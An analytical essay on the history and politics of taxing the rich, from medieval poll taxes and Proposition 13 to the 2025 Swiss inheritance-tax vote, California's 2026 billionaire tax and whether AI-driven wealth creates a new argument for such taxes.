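Most popular revolts have been against taxes that fell on ordinary people. In 1377 the English Parliament granted a tax of four pence a head. Two years later it tried a graduated version, in which the greatest duke owed 400 times as much as a labourer. In late 1380 it returned to a nearly flat tax at three times the original rate, which cost a labourer three or four days' wages. People hid from the collectors, who had counted about 1.36 million taxpayers in 1377 but found only 0.9 million in 1381. When officials went to Essex to look for the rest, the villages rebelled. The rebels, who also wanted an end to serfdom, occupied London and beheaded the archbishop of Canterbury and the royal treasurer. The king's men killed the rebels' leader, Wat Tyler, and put down the revolt, but Parliament did not try another such tax for more than a century.

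The first large tax revolt in the United States was about whiskey. Farmers beyond the Appalachian mountains distilled their grain because whiskey was cheaper to transport, and they often used it as money. Under a 1791 federal tax, large distillers could pay as little as about 6 cents a gallon, while small ones paid about 9. In 1794 several hundred armed men burned down a tax inspector's house in Pennsylvania. George Washington sent nearly 13,000 militiamen, and the rebels dispersed without a battle. Congress repealed the tax in 1802.

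In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax in England and Wales with a charge on each adult, a year after doing so in Scotland. Each council set one amount, so a couple in a mansion owed the same as a couple in a small flat, although the poorest people got rebates. About 200,000 people joined a protest in London that March, which ended in a riot, and millions did not pay. Thatcher resigned in November, partly because of the tax, and her successor replaced it in 1993 with one based on the value of homes.

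France's "yellow vest" protests began in November 2018, when about 280,000 people blocked roads over a planned increase in fuel tax. The increase would have cost the most for people who lived far from work and had no train. The government dropped it within three weeks. Many protesters also wanted President Emmanuel Macron to bring back the wealth tax, which he had replaced that January with a tax on property alone.

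The French case shows that people can rebel against one tax while demanding another on the rich. A tax confined to very large fortunes avoids the most common cause of revolt, and in California in 2026 its supporters were the ones who argued from unfairness. Their statement in the California Secretary of State's voter guide urged people to "stop sticking the middle class with the bill". Opponents also argued from unfairness. *‘Trojan horse’* (Ma, 2026) reports that the top 1% of California households have recently paid 40% to 50% of the state's personal income tax. That share is large, but it is a poor measure of how heavily the state taxes billionaires, since much of their gain never appears as income.

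### Intrusion

Britain first taxed incomes in 1799 to pay for its war with France. Many merchants hated showing their accounts to officials, who were often their neighbours. To meet this complaint, a new version in 1803 split income into five categories, such as rent and salaries, and assessed each one separately, so that no official needed to know anyone's total income.

After Napoleon's defeat, the British government wanted to keep the income tax at half its wartime rate of 10%, but it received hundreds of petitions against the tax, and in March 1816 the House of Commons abolished it by 238 votes to 201. Parliament also ordered officials to destroy the records. The government lost about a fifth of its revenue and came to depend more on duties on goods such as sugar, tea and beer, which took a larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. Robert Peel brought the income tax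 back in 1842 for what was meant to be three years, and Britain has had one ever since.

The method of 1803 would not work for a wealth tax, because whether someone owes the tax depends on their total net worth, and one official has to see all of it. A high threshold would help, because the government would investigate hundreds of people instead of millions. But the government would still have to investigate some people who turn out to owe nothing, such as an owner who says that a private company is worth $950 million.

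### Unlawfulness

In 1894 Congress passed a 2% tax on incomes above $4,000, far more than most Americans earned. Charles Pollock, a shareholder in the Farmers' Loan and Trust Company, sued to stop the company from paying it. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and in 1895 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a tax on income from property was direct.

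Dividing a tax among states by population makes it almost useless against concentrated wealth. Suppose two states have five million people each, so a tax on billionaires must raise the same $10 billion in both. If billionaires own $1 trillion in the first state and $20 billion in the second, they pay 1% of their wealth in the first and 50% in the second. A third state of the same size would owe $10 billion even if it had no billionaires.

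The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, reversed the Supreme Court's 1895 decision in Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co. It lets Congress tax incomes without dividing the tax among the states by population, but it doesn't mention wealth. Lawyers still disagree about whether a federal wealth tax would be a direct tax, which would have to be divided that way. In 2024 the Court avoided deciding whether Congress can tax unrealised gains as income. If it ruled against a wealth tax, supporters would need another amendment, which any 13 states could block.

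The rule does not apply to state taxes, so it did not block Proposition 40. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40* nevertheless predicted substantial constitutional challenges to the measure. A lawsuit can help a taxpayer even if it eventually fails, because delaying a bill for ten years gives the taxpayer that much longer to rearrange a fortune or win an election.

### Harm to the people it should help

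Andrew Mellon, a banker and one of the richest men in America, became Treasury secretary in 1921, when the top income tax rate was 73%. He argued that rates this high raised less money than lower ones would. He also said they hurt workers because the rich bought tax-exempt government bonds instead of investing in businesses that employed people.

Mellon argued that high tax rates pushed wealthy investors into tax-exempt bonds. At a top rate of 73%, an investor in the top bracket who could get 4% from a tax-exempt bond needed 14.8% from a taxable investment to do as well. At a top rate of 25%, the investor needed only 5.3%. Mellon also pointed out that 1,296 people had reported incomes above $300,000 in 1916, but only 246 had in 1921.

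Congress cut the top rate in steps to 25% by 1926, and the income tax raised more in 1928 than in 1921. Mellon was probably right that 73% was too high for a tax that people could so easily avoid by buying tax-exempt bonds. The rest of his case is harder to confirm. The country was in a recession in 1921 and a stock market boom in 1928, either of which would have changed top incomes greatly under any tax. Wages were higher in the 1920s, but that doesn't prove the tax cuts raised them. Congress could also have ended the exemption for new bonds, as Mellon himself wanted.

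A wealth tax would prevent the avoidance Mellon described, since it counts a bond whether or not the interest is taxable. In 2026 the corresponding worry was that the owners themselves would leave. The Hoover Institution expected Proposition 40 to raise revenue at first but put the permanent loss of income tax from departing billionaires at a net $25 billion. This is the most testable form of Mellon's argument, and it depends almost entirely on how many people leave because of the tax. Michel (2026), in *The High Costs of Taxing Wealth*, argued more broadly that the message of such a tax is "Don't get too successful here."

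### The thin end of the wedge

Opponents of a tax on the rich often warn that it will spread to everyone else. Justice Stephen Field gave this warning in the Pollock case: "The present assault upon capital is but the beginning." The American income tax is the best evidence for this view.

| Year | Income exempt for a single person | Lowest rate | Top rate | Americans covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
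| 1913 | $3,000 | 1% | 7% | Fewer than 1 in 100 filed a return |
| 1939 | $1,000 | 4% | 79% | 1 in 20 |
| 1945 | $500 | 23% | 94% | Nearly 3 in 4 |

The last two coverage figures, which include dependents, come from Zelenak (2014), *Tearing Out the Income Tax by the (Grass)Roots*. If the exemption had kept up with prices, it would have been about $5,400 in 1945. Congress cut it instead, mainly to pay for the Second World War, and in 1943 it made employers deduct the tax from wages. The warning of 1895 was therefore right about how the tax would change, but the change took a world war. Without the income tax, Congress would have had to pay for the war another way, probably by taxing what ordinary people bought.

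Some other taxes on the rich have stayed narrow. The federal estate tax dates from 1916, and even at its peak in the 1970s it applied to only about 8% of adult deaths. It now exempts the first $15 million of an estate. By contrast, Congress created a minimum tax in 1969 after learning that 155 people with high incomes had paid no income tax. It did not adjust the tax for inflation, and by 2017 about five million households were paying its successor.

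A billionaire tax could spread in the same way. If prices rise by 3% a year and nobody adjusts a $1 billion threshold, after 30 years it will be worth about $412 million in today's money. A government short of money would also be strongly tempted to lower the threshold deliberately, because American billionaires own about $8 trillion, less than 5% of the country's household wealth. Norway's wealth tax covers about 15% of taxpayers, which shows that these taxes need not be confined to the very rich.

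In 2026 opponents called Proposition 40 a "Trojan horse" that would eventually reach every Californian. They pointed to a clause allowing the legislature to amend the measure by a two-thirds vote. Ma notes that any amendment had to be consistent with the measure's purposes and further them, and that courts could have reviewed it. Courts have allowed some changes to other ballot measures and rejected others. In 1995 the state supreme court said lawmakers could make changes that advanced the voters' intent "by any reasonable construction", but in 2019 an appeals court rejected an amendment that conflicted with a law's main purpose.

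The clause was a weak reason to expect the tax to spread, because a tax on ordinary savers would be very hard to present as furthering a "Billionaire Tax Act". A better reason is that supporters of a later cause could have put a new, wider tax on the ballot regardless of Proposition 40's wording.

### Hirschman's three objections

In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), the economist Albert Hirschman looked for patterns in two centuries of arguments against reform. He began with perversity, the claim that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. In a 1991 book, quoted in Memex's *Reactionary rhetoric*, he added futility, the claim that a reform will not noticeably reduce the problem, and jeopardy, the claim that it will endanger something valuable that people already have. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) gives liberty and economic growth as examples of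 what a reform might endanger, and notes that the left uses these arguments too.

Opponents of Proposition 40 made all three arguments in one sentence of the voter guide. They said the measure would hurt the economy and the state budget (perversity), had a loophole exposing everyone to new taxes (jeopardy), and did "nothing to lower healthcare costs" (futility).

| Earlier prediction | Type | Outcome | Counterpart in 2026 |
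|---|---|---|---|
| High rates will cost revenue and hurt workers (Mellon, 1920s) | Perversity | Right about avoidance; harm to workers unproven | The state will lose $25 billion (Hoover Institution) |
| People will not pay a flat charge on every adult (Britain, 1990) | Futility | Largely right | The rich will escape the tax |
| An income tax kept in peacetime will become permanent (Britain, 1816) | Jeopardy | Right, after 1842 | The one-off levy will return |
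| A tax on the rich will spread (United States, 1895) | Jeopardy | Right within 50 years | "Trojan horse" (Ma) |
| The income tax will end private property (United States, 1950s) | Jeopardy | Wrong | Founders will stop building companies |

Predictions that a tax would last or spread have proved more accurate than predictions of ruin. Zelenak describes how Frank Chodorov warned in his 1954 book *The Income Tax: Root of All Evil* that the government would end up with all the capital and everyone would work for it as slaves. T. Coleman Andrews, who had just stepped down as head of the federal tax agency, likewise said that the government would own everything. Seventy years later, private fortunes are larger than ever. But the record is skewed toward taxes that grew, because historians forget many that stayed small.

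The perversity and futility arguments are also hard to combine, since a tax that billionaires can easily avoid gives them no reason to leave. An opponent can consistently argue that some will hide their money and others will leave, but then has to estimate how many will do each.

Mises Review, a libertarian publication, objects that almost any argument against a proposal will fit one of Hirschman's types unless it attacks the proposal's aims. This criticism is fair, so recognising an argument as an old one does not refute it. Hirschman's scheme also leaves out moral objections, such as Hampden's objection to ship money, which did not depend on whether the tax would produce ships. Someone who thinks a founder is entitled to their entire fortune will not change their mind because fewer wealthy people leave than forecast.

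### Proposition 13

The most influential American tax revolt of the last century opposed the property tax on homes, a partial wealth tax. *The Permanent Tax Revolt* (Martin, 2008) argues that the revolt's supporters wanted to get back a tax break they had lost, and that it was not a backlash against big government.

Tropics of Meta's *Stalking the Tax Man* (2011) sets out Martin's account. For decades, local assessors recorded homes at far less than market value, because many were elected and none wanted the blame for a tax increase. Suppose the rules called for recording homes at 25% of market value, but an assessor recorded a $20,000 house at $2,000 instead of $5,000. At a tax of $10 per $100 of recorded value, the owner would pay $200 a year instead of $500. According to a passage from Martin's book in Marginal Revolution's *The permanent tax revolt* (2008), this hidden subsidy was worth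 ten times as much as the tax deduction for mortgage interest, and only Social Security and Medicare gave Americans more.

In the 1960s, states began requiring assessors to use the same percentage of market value for everyone and to keep their figures up to date. This was fairer, since the old system had often favoured people with connections. But the reform also ended the subsidy many homeowners had received under the old system, gave them a common opponent in the state government, and tied their tax to house prices.

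California's house prices then soared. The average property tax rate was 2.67%, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Common Claims About Proposition 13* (2016). At that rate, the tax on a house doubled from $1,335 to $2,670 if its value rose from $50,000 to $100,000, even if the owner was a pensioner whose income had not changed. The Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association's *Proposition 13 look back*, an account from the winning side, says assessors raised some values by 50% to 100% in a single year. By late 1977, more than 1.5 million people had signed petitions for a limit on property taxes. An appraiser interviewed by KPBS (2018) remembered worried owners phoning after new valuations went out in May 1978.

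California voters passed Proposition 13 in June 1978 by nearly two to one. It capped the property tax rate at 1%, returned assessed values to their mid-1970s level, and limited their growth to 2% a year until the property was sold. The owner of a home assessed at $50,000 would have paid about $500. Property tax payments fell by roughly 60% statewide.

Reassessment cannot be the whole explanation, because Californians had rejected property tax limits in 1968 and 1972, when the reform was already under way. Inflation made the new system much more painful. The California Budget Center's *Proposition 13* (1997) also blames a large state surplus and a legislature that did nothing with it. Homeowners could see that the state had money to spare while their own bills kept rising. Martin still explains convincingly why the anger was about property tax in particular.

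The state at first averted the disaster that opponents had predicted for local services by using its surplus to replace much of the lost money. However, Martin cites later studies linking such tax limits to larger classes and lower test scores. The measure also created a new privilege for some homeowners. In 2014, Bay Area homeowners of similar age and income, with homes worth about $600,000, paid between $1,350 and $7,500 in property tax. Voters have kept the measure anyway, and in 2020 they narrowly rejected a proposal to tax commercial property at market value.

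A tax on fortunes above $1 billion would share two features of the Californian system, although nobody would be billed for the family home. Owners would owe cash on gains they had not realised, and their bills would follow market prices. The comparison is especially relevant to governments that undervalue assets, such as Norway's, whose low valuations of private companies are the same kind of hidden subsidy that American homeowners once had. Correcting the values might raise more money than a higher rate, but it would increase many business owners' tax bills at once, and they would know the government was responsible.

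### How campaigns against taxing the rich worked

Homeowners in 1978 were defending their own budgets, but campaigns to cut taxes on the rich had to recruit people who would gain little or nothing directly. Martin traces a century of these campaigns in *Rich People's Movements* (2013), the subject of Zelenak's review. Rich people usually influence Congress through lobbying and donations. Martin finds that when that failed, they turned to petitions and public meetings, and that organisers borrowed these tactics from earlier movements, including the campaign for women's suffrage.

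In the first of these campaigns, in the 1920s, an organiser named J. A. Arnold set up "tax clubs", especially in Texas and Iowa, to demand lower top rates. Most of the leading members were rural bankers with incomes far below the top bracket. They competed with federal land banks, which sold tax-exempt bonds. For an investor taxed at 46%, a 4% land bank bond gave the same after-tax return as a taxable bond paying 7.4%. At a top rate of 25%, the bankers had to offer only 5.3% to match it, so a tax cut for millionaires made their own business more profitable. The clubs helped to win the 1926 tax cut.

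Arnold then worked on a constitutional amendment to cap the income tax at 25%. By the end of 1951 its supporters needed only six more states to force a constitutional convention, but the campaign faded, partly because a convention might have proposed other amendments. A more radical group now wanted to abolish the income tax. The factory owner Vivian Kellems founded the Liberty Belles, a women's organisation, in 1951 to campaign for abolition. Zelenak attributes the change of aim mainly to the spread of the tax during the war. Abolition would have saved most families nothing before 1940, but once the tax covered three quarters of Americans, the campaigners could offer nearly everyone a tax cut.

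Martin and Zelenak disagree about why people who were not rich joined. In a summary for The Society Pages, a sociology website, Martin explains that people with even a little property see a higher top rate as a sign that Congress is about to break a settled bargain, and that they will be next. Zelenak thinks this is largely wrong, because very few people were close to the top rates. Only 0.3% of tax returns in 1958 and 0.8% in 1977 were subject to a rate above 50%. He points instead to a widespread belief that people have a right to what they earn before tax, and to proposals that combined large tax cuts for the rich with small ones for everyone else.

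Zelenak's figures show that few supporters were paying high rates, but they do not rule out a fear of future increases. Someone who had watched the income tax grow from a tax on a few into a tax on nearly everyone had some reason to worry. Both explanations can be true, and they have different consequences for a billionaire tax. Its opponents cannot offer the majority a tax cut, since repeal would save money for only a few hundred people. They can appeal to principle, to the fear that the tax will spread, or to the interests of people who depend on the state budget. The voter guide's statement against Proposition 40 listed teachers, doctors and firefighters among the measure's opponents but did not list any billionaires.

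According to Martin, protests have followed every substantial increase in taxes on the rich for at least a century, then dwindled until the next increase. Congress has usually ignored them. Their two great successes were the tax cuts of 1926 and 2001, both passed when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress. The 2001 cuts phased out the estate tax, though it fully disappeared only for 2010. Republicans have held all three in four separate periods since 2000, so a federal wealth tax would probably face its first serious repeal attempt before long.

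## When voters have accepted taxing the rich

From 1932 to 1981 the top US income tax rate never fell below 63%, despite repeated campaigns against it. Voters in several other democracies also tolerated similar rates for decades. The prospects for a wealth tax depend partly on why voters accepted such rates and whether those reasons could apply again.

### Three arguments about fairness

*Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the first chapter of *Taxing the Rich* (2016) by the political scientists Scheve and Stasavage, describes three arguments that have dominated debates about fair taxation. The equal treatment argument is that everyone should pay the same tax rate, just as everyone has one vote. The ability to pay argument is that the rich should pay a higher rate because a dollar matters less to them. The compensatory argument is that the rich should pay more to offset an advantage the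 state gave them or a burden they escaped.

Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 and a banker earns $5 million. Under a flat 20% income tax, the nurse pays $10,000 and the banker pays $1 million. Someone who believes in ability to pay will think the nurse gives up more and will want the banker to pay a higher rate, though the principle doesn't determine how much higher. Now suppose the state also taxes goods in shops, which costs the nurse 8% of her income and the banker 1%. Someone who believes in equal treatment then has a reason to raise the banker's income tax to 27%, so that both pay 28% in total.

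Scheve and Stasavage consider the compensatory argument the most powerful because it can persuade people who would otherwise want a flat rate. Ability to pay has been the most common argument for taxing the rich, but on its own it has seldom led to taxing them much more heavily than everyone else.

### The effect of mass war

Scheve and Stasavage collected top income and inheritance tax rates from 1800 to 2013 for 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. The rates were very low throughout the nineteenth century, rose steeply after 1914, and have fallen far since the decades after the Second World War. The top US income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, and Britain's rose from about 8% to more than 50%.

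Their explanation is that governments conscripted men but not wealth for the two world wars. Rich men found it easier to get exemptions, and many were too old to fight. Factory owners also profited from wartime orders. Britain's Labour Party demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of labour, and parties on the right had to make concessions to stay electable. After 1945 the argument slowly lost force as memories of the war faded. Supporters of high rates could then appeal only to ability to pay, and the rates eventually came down.

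Scheve and Stasavage also tested other explanations.

| Explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| Poor voters outnumber rich ones | Many countries waited a long time after adopting progressive taxes before charging high rates, and some never did |
| Voters respond to inequality | Governments rarely raised top rates because inequality was high, though inequality fell after they raised them |
| Governments needed more money | Average revenue rose from 20% of GDP in 1950 to 43%, while top rates fell |
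| The rich gained control of politics | Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004, though private money matters much less in their politics than in America's |
| Slow growth made high rates look harmful | Governments in recent decades did not, on average, cut top rates when growth slowed |

In two centuries of data, inequality alone has not led voters to demand higher taxes. This is evidence against the expectation of many wealth tax supporters that voters will eventually demand them if automation makes a few people enormously rich.

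### Objections to the war explanation

The spread of the vote may have mattered more than the table suggests. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, partly because so many had fought, so the effects of war and democracy are hard to separate. A compensatory argument also works only if the people who made the sacrifice can vote or threaten the government in some other way.

The reply about revenue is also incomplete, because it shows only that governments could grow in peacetime without high top rates, and a world war requires enormous sums at once. Britain fought Napoleon for years with an income tax of no more than 10%, which offers some support for Scheve and Stasavage. But Britain had no mass electorate then, so this case cannot show whether conscription or the vote made the difference.

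Some countries do not fit the pattern. The United States raised its top rate from 25% to 63% in 1932 and to 79% in 1936, during a peacetime depression. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars, yet its top rate was above 80% in the late 1970s. According to the Cato Institute's review of *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage find that only mass mobilisation pushed top rates above 50%. That may be true on average across 20 countries, but a severe depression or a strong labour movement can apparently do so too.

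War also did not always lead to heavy taxes on the rich. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, a study of up to 18 countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) argue that the rich resist wartime taxes because they expect the war to destroy some of their wealth. They find that mass warfare raised the tax burden on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase. If this is right, a convincing new argument for taxing billionaires might still fail, because today's billionaires have ample resources to fight the tax.

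New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* points out that Scheve and Stasavage explain tax policy through the rhetoric its advocates used. Politicians may have wanted the money first and found the argument afterwards. Scheve and Stasavage accept that parties sometimes use compensatory arguments this way. But even an insincere politician chooses arguments that win votes, so the rhetoric is still evidence of what voters found persuasive.

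### Whether AI creates a new compensatory argument

Scheve and Stasavage doubt that mass conscription will return, since drones and guided missiles have made huge armies unnecessary. They conclude that large new taxes on the rich would need a compensatory argument suited to peacetime. AI provides grounds for several such arguments.

One argument is that the public paid for much of the research behind AI. American and Canadian agencies funded work on neural networks for decades before it was profitable, and a few companies now earn most of the money. But the researchers published their results for anyone to use, so access to them was not much of a privilege, even if some people made far more of it than others. The argument is stronger where the state gave particular companies something their rivals could not get, such as a subsidy or exclusive access to data.

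AI companies also trained their models on text that millions of people wrote, usually without paying them. This is a reason for the companies to pay the writers, but it gives the government no obvious claim on the fortune of someone who owns supermarkets. Courts can handle some of the writers' claims directly. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies, although the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal.

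The closest parallel to conscription is the worker who loses a job to a machine while its owner gets richer. Differences in scale and in the government's role weaken the parallel. The United States put about 16 million people in uniform during the Second World War, roughly 12% of its population, or about 40 million people at today's population. Barr and others have so far found little job loss from AI. The state also orders conscription, while companies decide for themselves to replace workers. Scheve and Stasavage stress that voters tax the rich when they believe the deck is stacked and "the government did the stacking." If a government subsidised automation to keep ahead of a foreign rival, the comparison with war would be much more convincing.

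The tax code already gives some advantage to employers who replace workers with machines. In an August 2026 essay quoted in *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option* (Pringle, 2026), Gates points out that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off a robot at once. This is a compensatory argument because the advantage comes from the state. However, Scheve and Stasavage note that the most direct way to correct a privilege is often to remove it. Congress could tax machines and workers more evenly, and the argument would then support a wealth tax only on fortunes already built under the old rules.

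Older compensatory arguments may be more useful. Scheve and Stasavage suggest reusing the nineteenth-century argument that progressive income taxes were needed because other taxes fell mainly on the poor. They also note that some of the richest people pay a lower rate than the merely well off, which violates equal treatment. Zucman's 2% minimum tax fits this argument well because it affects only billionaires who pay less than the minimum. A 5% tax on top of existing taxes is harder to defend on those grounds. Scheve and Stasavage expect such arguments to produce moderate tax increases at most.

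### What innovators deserve

The strongest reply to the compensatory argument is that innovators have already given the public far more than they received. In a 2004 paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth with profits and found that companies passed nearly all of the gain on to customers as lower prices. At that rate, an innovation worth $1 trillion to society would earn its maker $22 billion.

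The estimate is an average for the whole economy, so it may not apply to AI companies if they can keep competitors out. It also measures what companies kept, and a founder is only one of many people who contributed to a company's success. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't measure how much of an innovation's value would not have existed without the innovator.

If a product is worth $100 billion a year to society forever, and future benefits count for 5% less each year, its total value is about $2 trillion, of which the innovator keeps $44 billion. If a rival would have launched the same product a year later, the innovator added only one year of benefits, or about $100 billion, and keeps 44% of it. If the rival was only three months behind, she added about $25 billion and keeps more than she added. The length of a rival's delay matters a great deal for AI developers, because competitors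 often release similar models within months of each other.

Nordhaus's figure is more useful as a warning about incentives. If innovators keep 2.2% of the value they create, a tax that deters an innovation with $1 billion of expected profit deprives everyone else of about $44 billion in value. This is a good reason for caution even if founders deserve nothing, though it has little bearing on fortunes whose owners stopped innovating long ago.

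The philosopher Robert Nozick made a different objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, whether or not they deserve it. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. Since the fans gave the money freely, Nozick argued, nobody has a right to take it back. He compared taxing someone's earnings to forcing them to work for others. He would presumably object even more to a wealth tax, which taxes the same holdings every year.

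In Nozick's theory, whether people are entitled to their property depends on how they got it. He held that past injustices call for correction, so a company that took training data unlawfully would not be entitled to everything it earned from that data. He also thought patents should expire, partly because someone else would eventually have made the same invention. But he would require the government to show what a particular owner did wrong, and a tax on everyone with more than $1 billion applies whether or not they did anything wrong.

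The table applies these arguments to three people. The founder built an AI company and owns $10 billion of its shares. The investor bought $10 million of the shares early, and they are now worth $1 billion. The heir inherited $10 billion from a supermarket chain and keeps it in government bonds.

| | Founder | Investor | Heir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves the money | For what she added | For taking a risk and choosing well, but luck also played a part | No |
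| Entitled to it, according to Nozick | If the company acted justly | If the company acted justly | If the family acquired it justly |
| Owes something for public research, training data or lost jobs | Yes, if the argument succeeds | Yes, as much per share as the founder | No |
| 2% wealth tax with no exemption | $200 million a year | $20 million a year | $200 million a year |

The compensatory arguments based on AI apply to the founder and the investor but not to the heir. Arguments from desert favor taxing the heir most, because the heir has done the least to earn a fortune. A wealth tax charges all three the same rate, so none of these arguments fits it exactly. A political case for taxing all large fortunes has to rest on something they share, such as the power they give their owners. Scheve and Stasavage mention fear of oligarchy as an old reason to tax the rich, but in their data it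 did not make democracies respond to inequality.

### What survey experiments have found

Scheve and Stasavage later surveyed people in Germany, Britain and the United States for *Equal Treatment and the Inelasticity of Tax Policy to Rising Inequality*. In all three countries, people with stronger beliefs in equal treatment were less likely to want higher taxes on the rich. In an experiment for an earlier working paper, *Why Tax Policy Does Not Respond to Rising Inequality*, some Americans read an article about the principle of "one person, one vote", which reduced their support for progressive taxes. Stasavage says in a Newswise release that voters who oppose higher rates are not uninformed or confused, but think such rates would be unfair.

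That is only partly true of the estate tax. *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) reports an online experiment with about 4,000 Americans in 2011 and 2012. Half of them used an interactive program that showed where their household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if growth since 1980 had been evenly shared. They were also told that high top tax rates had coincided with faster growth, and that the estate tax applied to only one estate in a thousand.

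| Opinion | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | Up 10 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | Up 5 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | Up 36 points |
| Government is trustworthy | 16% | Down 3 points |

The effect on support for the estate tax was almost unchanged when the researchers asked again a month later. Respondents had greatly overestimated how many families paid it, and learning the truth changed their minds. Such a correction would do less to raise support for a billionaire tax, because people can already tell from its name who pays. The sample was younger and more liberal than the country. About 20% of the people assigned to see the information dropped out, compared with 9% of the others, though those who finished were broadly similar in both groups.

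The fall in trust helps explain why concern about inequality had so little effect on support for other policies. Some respondents seem to have blamed the government for the inequality they had just learned about. In a follow-up experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues lowered people's trust in government by asking them about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. The questions did not make people less worried about poverty, but they reduced support for most anti-poverty programs. Evidence that billionaires influence politicians could therefore backfire as an argument for a wealth tax, because voters may not want to give those politicians more money.

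In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva surveyed about 2,800 Americans on the income tax and 2,400 on the estate tax in 2019. She showed some of them a short video about who gains and loses from taxes, the economic costs of taxes, or both. The videos that covered who gains and loses raised support for progressive taxes, while the one about costs alone had no effect. People's views of fairness and of the government predicted their opinions on tax policy better than their beliefs about economic damage did. This suggests that the arguments about investment and wages that economists focus on may matter less to voters.

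But her respondents disagreed about what was fair. Only 32% thought it fair that children from wealthy families have access to better amenities, such as schools, yet when she asked them to choose, 58% said wealthy parents should be able to pass on everything they own, even if some children start life much richer than others. Support for a tax also depended on how the money would be spent. Better schools for poor children were especially popular, and 76% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans were willing to accept higher taxes to pay for them.

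In a study published in 2020, Ray Fisman and co-authors described imaginary people with different incomes and fortunes to Americans and asked how much tax each should pay. The answers implied an annual tax of about 3% on inherited wealth and 0.8% on wealth saved from income. On a fortune of $10 million, that is $300,000 a year for an heir and $80,000 for a saver. This can be consistent with Stantcheva's 58%, since someone can accept inheritance and still think an heir should pay more than a saver. However, the leading American proposals would tax inherited and saved wealth at the same rate.

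Larry Bartels studied how Americans judged the 2001 tax cuts, which mainly benefited the wealthy. Most people who had noticed that inequality was rising thought it was bad, yet most of them still supported the cuts. Feeling that their own taxes were too high predicted their support, while their opinion of how much the rich paid hardly mattered. Few voters would have this motive in a vote on a billionaire tax alone.

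Few studies so far have tested whether AI changes these attitudes. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and found that even the nearest date did little to increase support for retraining programs or a universal basic income. But participants were responding to forecasts, and people may react differently once they or their neighbours lose jobs.

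### Switzerland's vote in November 2025

On 30 November 2025, Swiss voters rejected a 50% national tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs, or about $63 million. The youth wing of the Social Democrats had proposed it to pay for climate policy and expected it to raise 6 billion francs a year, while the federal tax authority estimated 4.3 billion. Very few families would have paid the tax, but 78.3% of voters opposed it, and it lost in every canton (Bloomberg's *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025)).

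The idea behind the tax was much more popular than the tax itself. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse November 2025* (2026), an official post-vote survey of 3,349 citizens, found that 53% of voters agreed that the richest should contribute more to climate protection because they cause more emissions. Even 45% of those who voted no agreed. Only 37% of voters who wanted higher taxes on high incomes voted for the proposal. Self-interest cannot explain the rejection, since about three quarters of voters with household incomes below 5,000 francs a month also voted no.

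Voters worried mainly about the tax's effects. In the survey, 71% agreed that it could endanger family firms, and 70% that rich people might leave or avoid the tax. The worry about firms had some basis. An heir whose only asset was a company worth 250 million francs would owe 100 million, which is more than eight years of profits if the company earned 12 million a year. An annual wealth tax of 2% above the same threshold would take 4 million a year, a third of the profit, but would not force an immediate sale.

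These percentages probably overstate how many people the two arguments persuaded, because agreeing with a statement in a survey is easy. When gfs.bern asked people who had voted no to give their main reason in their own words, only 10% mentioned rich people leaving and 9% mentioned family firms. A quarter gave general reasons, such as the plan being too extreme or poorly thought out, and a third gave no reason.

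Opposition grew during the campaign. An October poll reported by Swissinfo (2025) put it at 62%, and the pollsters expected it to rise further as voters paid less attention to the problem and more to the weaknesses of the proposed solution. Supporters of a tax have to defend the rate, the threshold, the enforcement and the use of the money, because opponents need to raise doubts about only one of them.

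The vote may be weaker evidence of how voters see other taxes on the rich, because the proposal combined an unusually high rate with climate spending. Half of those who ranked the environment above prosperity voted yes, compared with 7% of those who ranked prosperity first. But voters had also rejected a lower rate. In 2015 more than 70% of Swiss voters opposed a 20% tax on estates above 2 million francs to fund pensions, according to Wealth Professional's *In a haven for the ultra‑rich, voters reject a 50% inheritance tax*. Switzerland already taxes wealth every year, so some voters may have thought the rich were paying enough.

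### Amodei's bargain and Gates's view

Some wealthy people now argue for higher taxes on the rich. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that if AI produces great wealth and few jobs, the natural response is progressive taxation, either in general or on AI companies. He argues that the extreme inequality he expects justifies such a tax morally, and warns billionaires that if they do not support a good version, they will "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob." In June he suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

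The practical argument depends on how likely the bad version is. Suppose a good tax would eventually take 20% of a fortune and a bad one 60%. If the good tax completely removes the risk of the bad one, a billionaire gains by supporting it only if that risk is above one in three. If it only halves the risk, the threshold rises to one in two. Swiss voters rejected a harsh tax by a wide margin in 2025, and Californians rejected a billionaire tax a year later, so "inevitably" is too strong on present evidence. Mass unemployment could quickly make a harsh tax more likely, but by then the chance to agree on a milder one might have passed.

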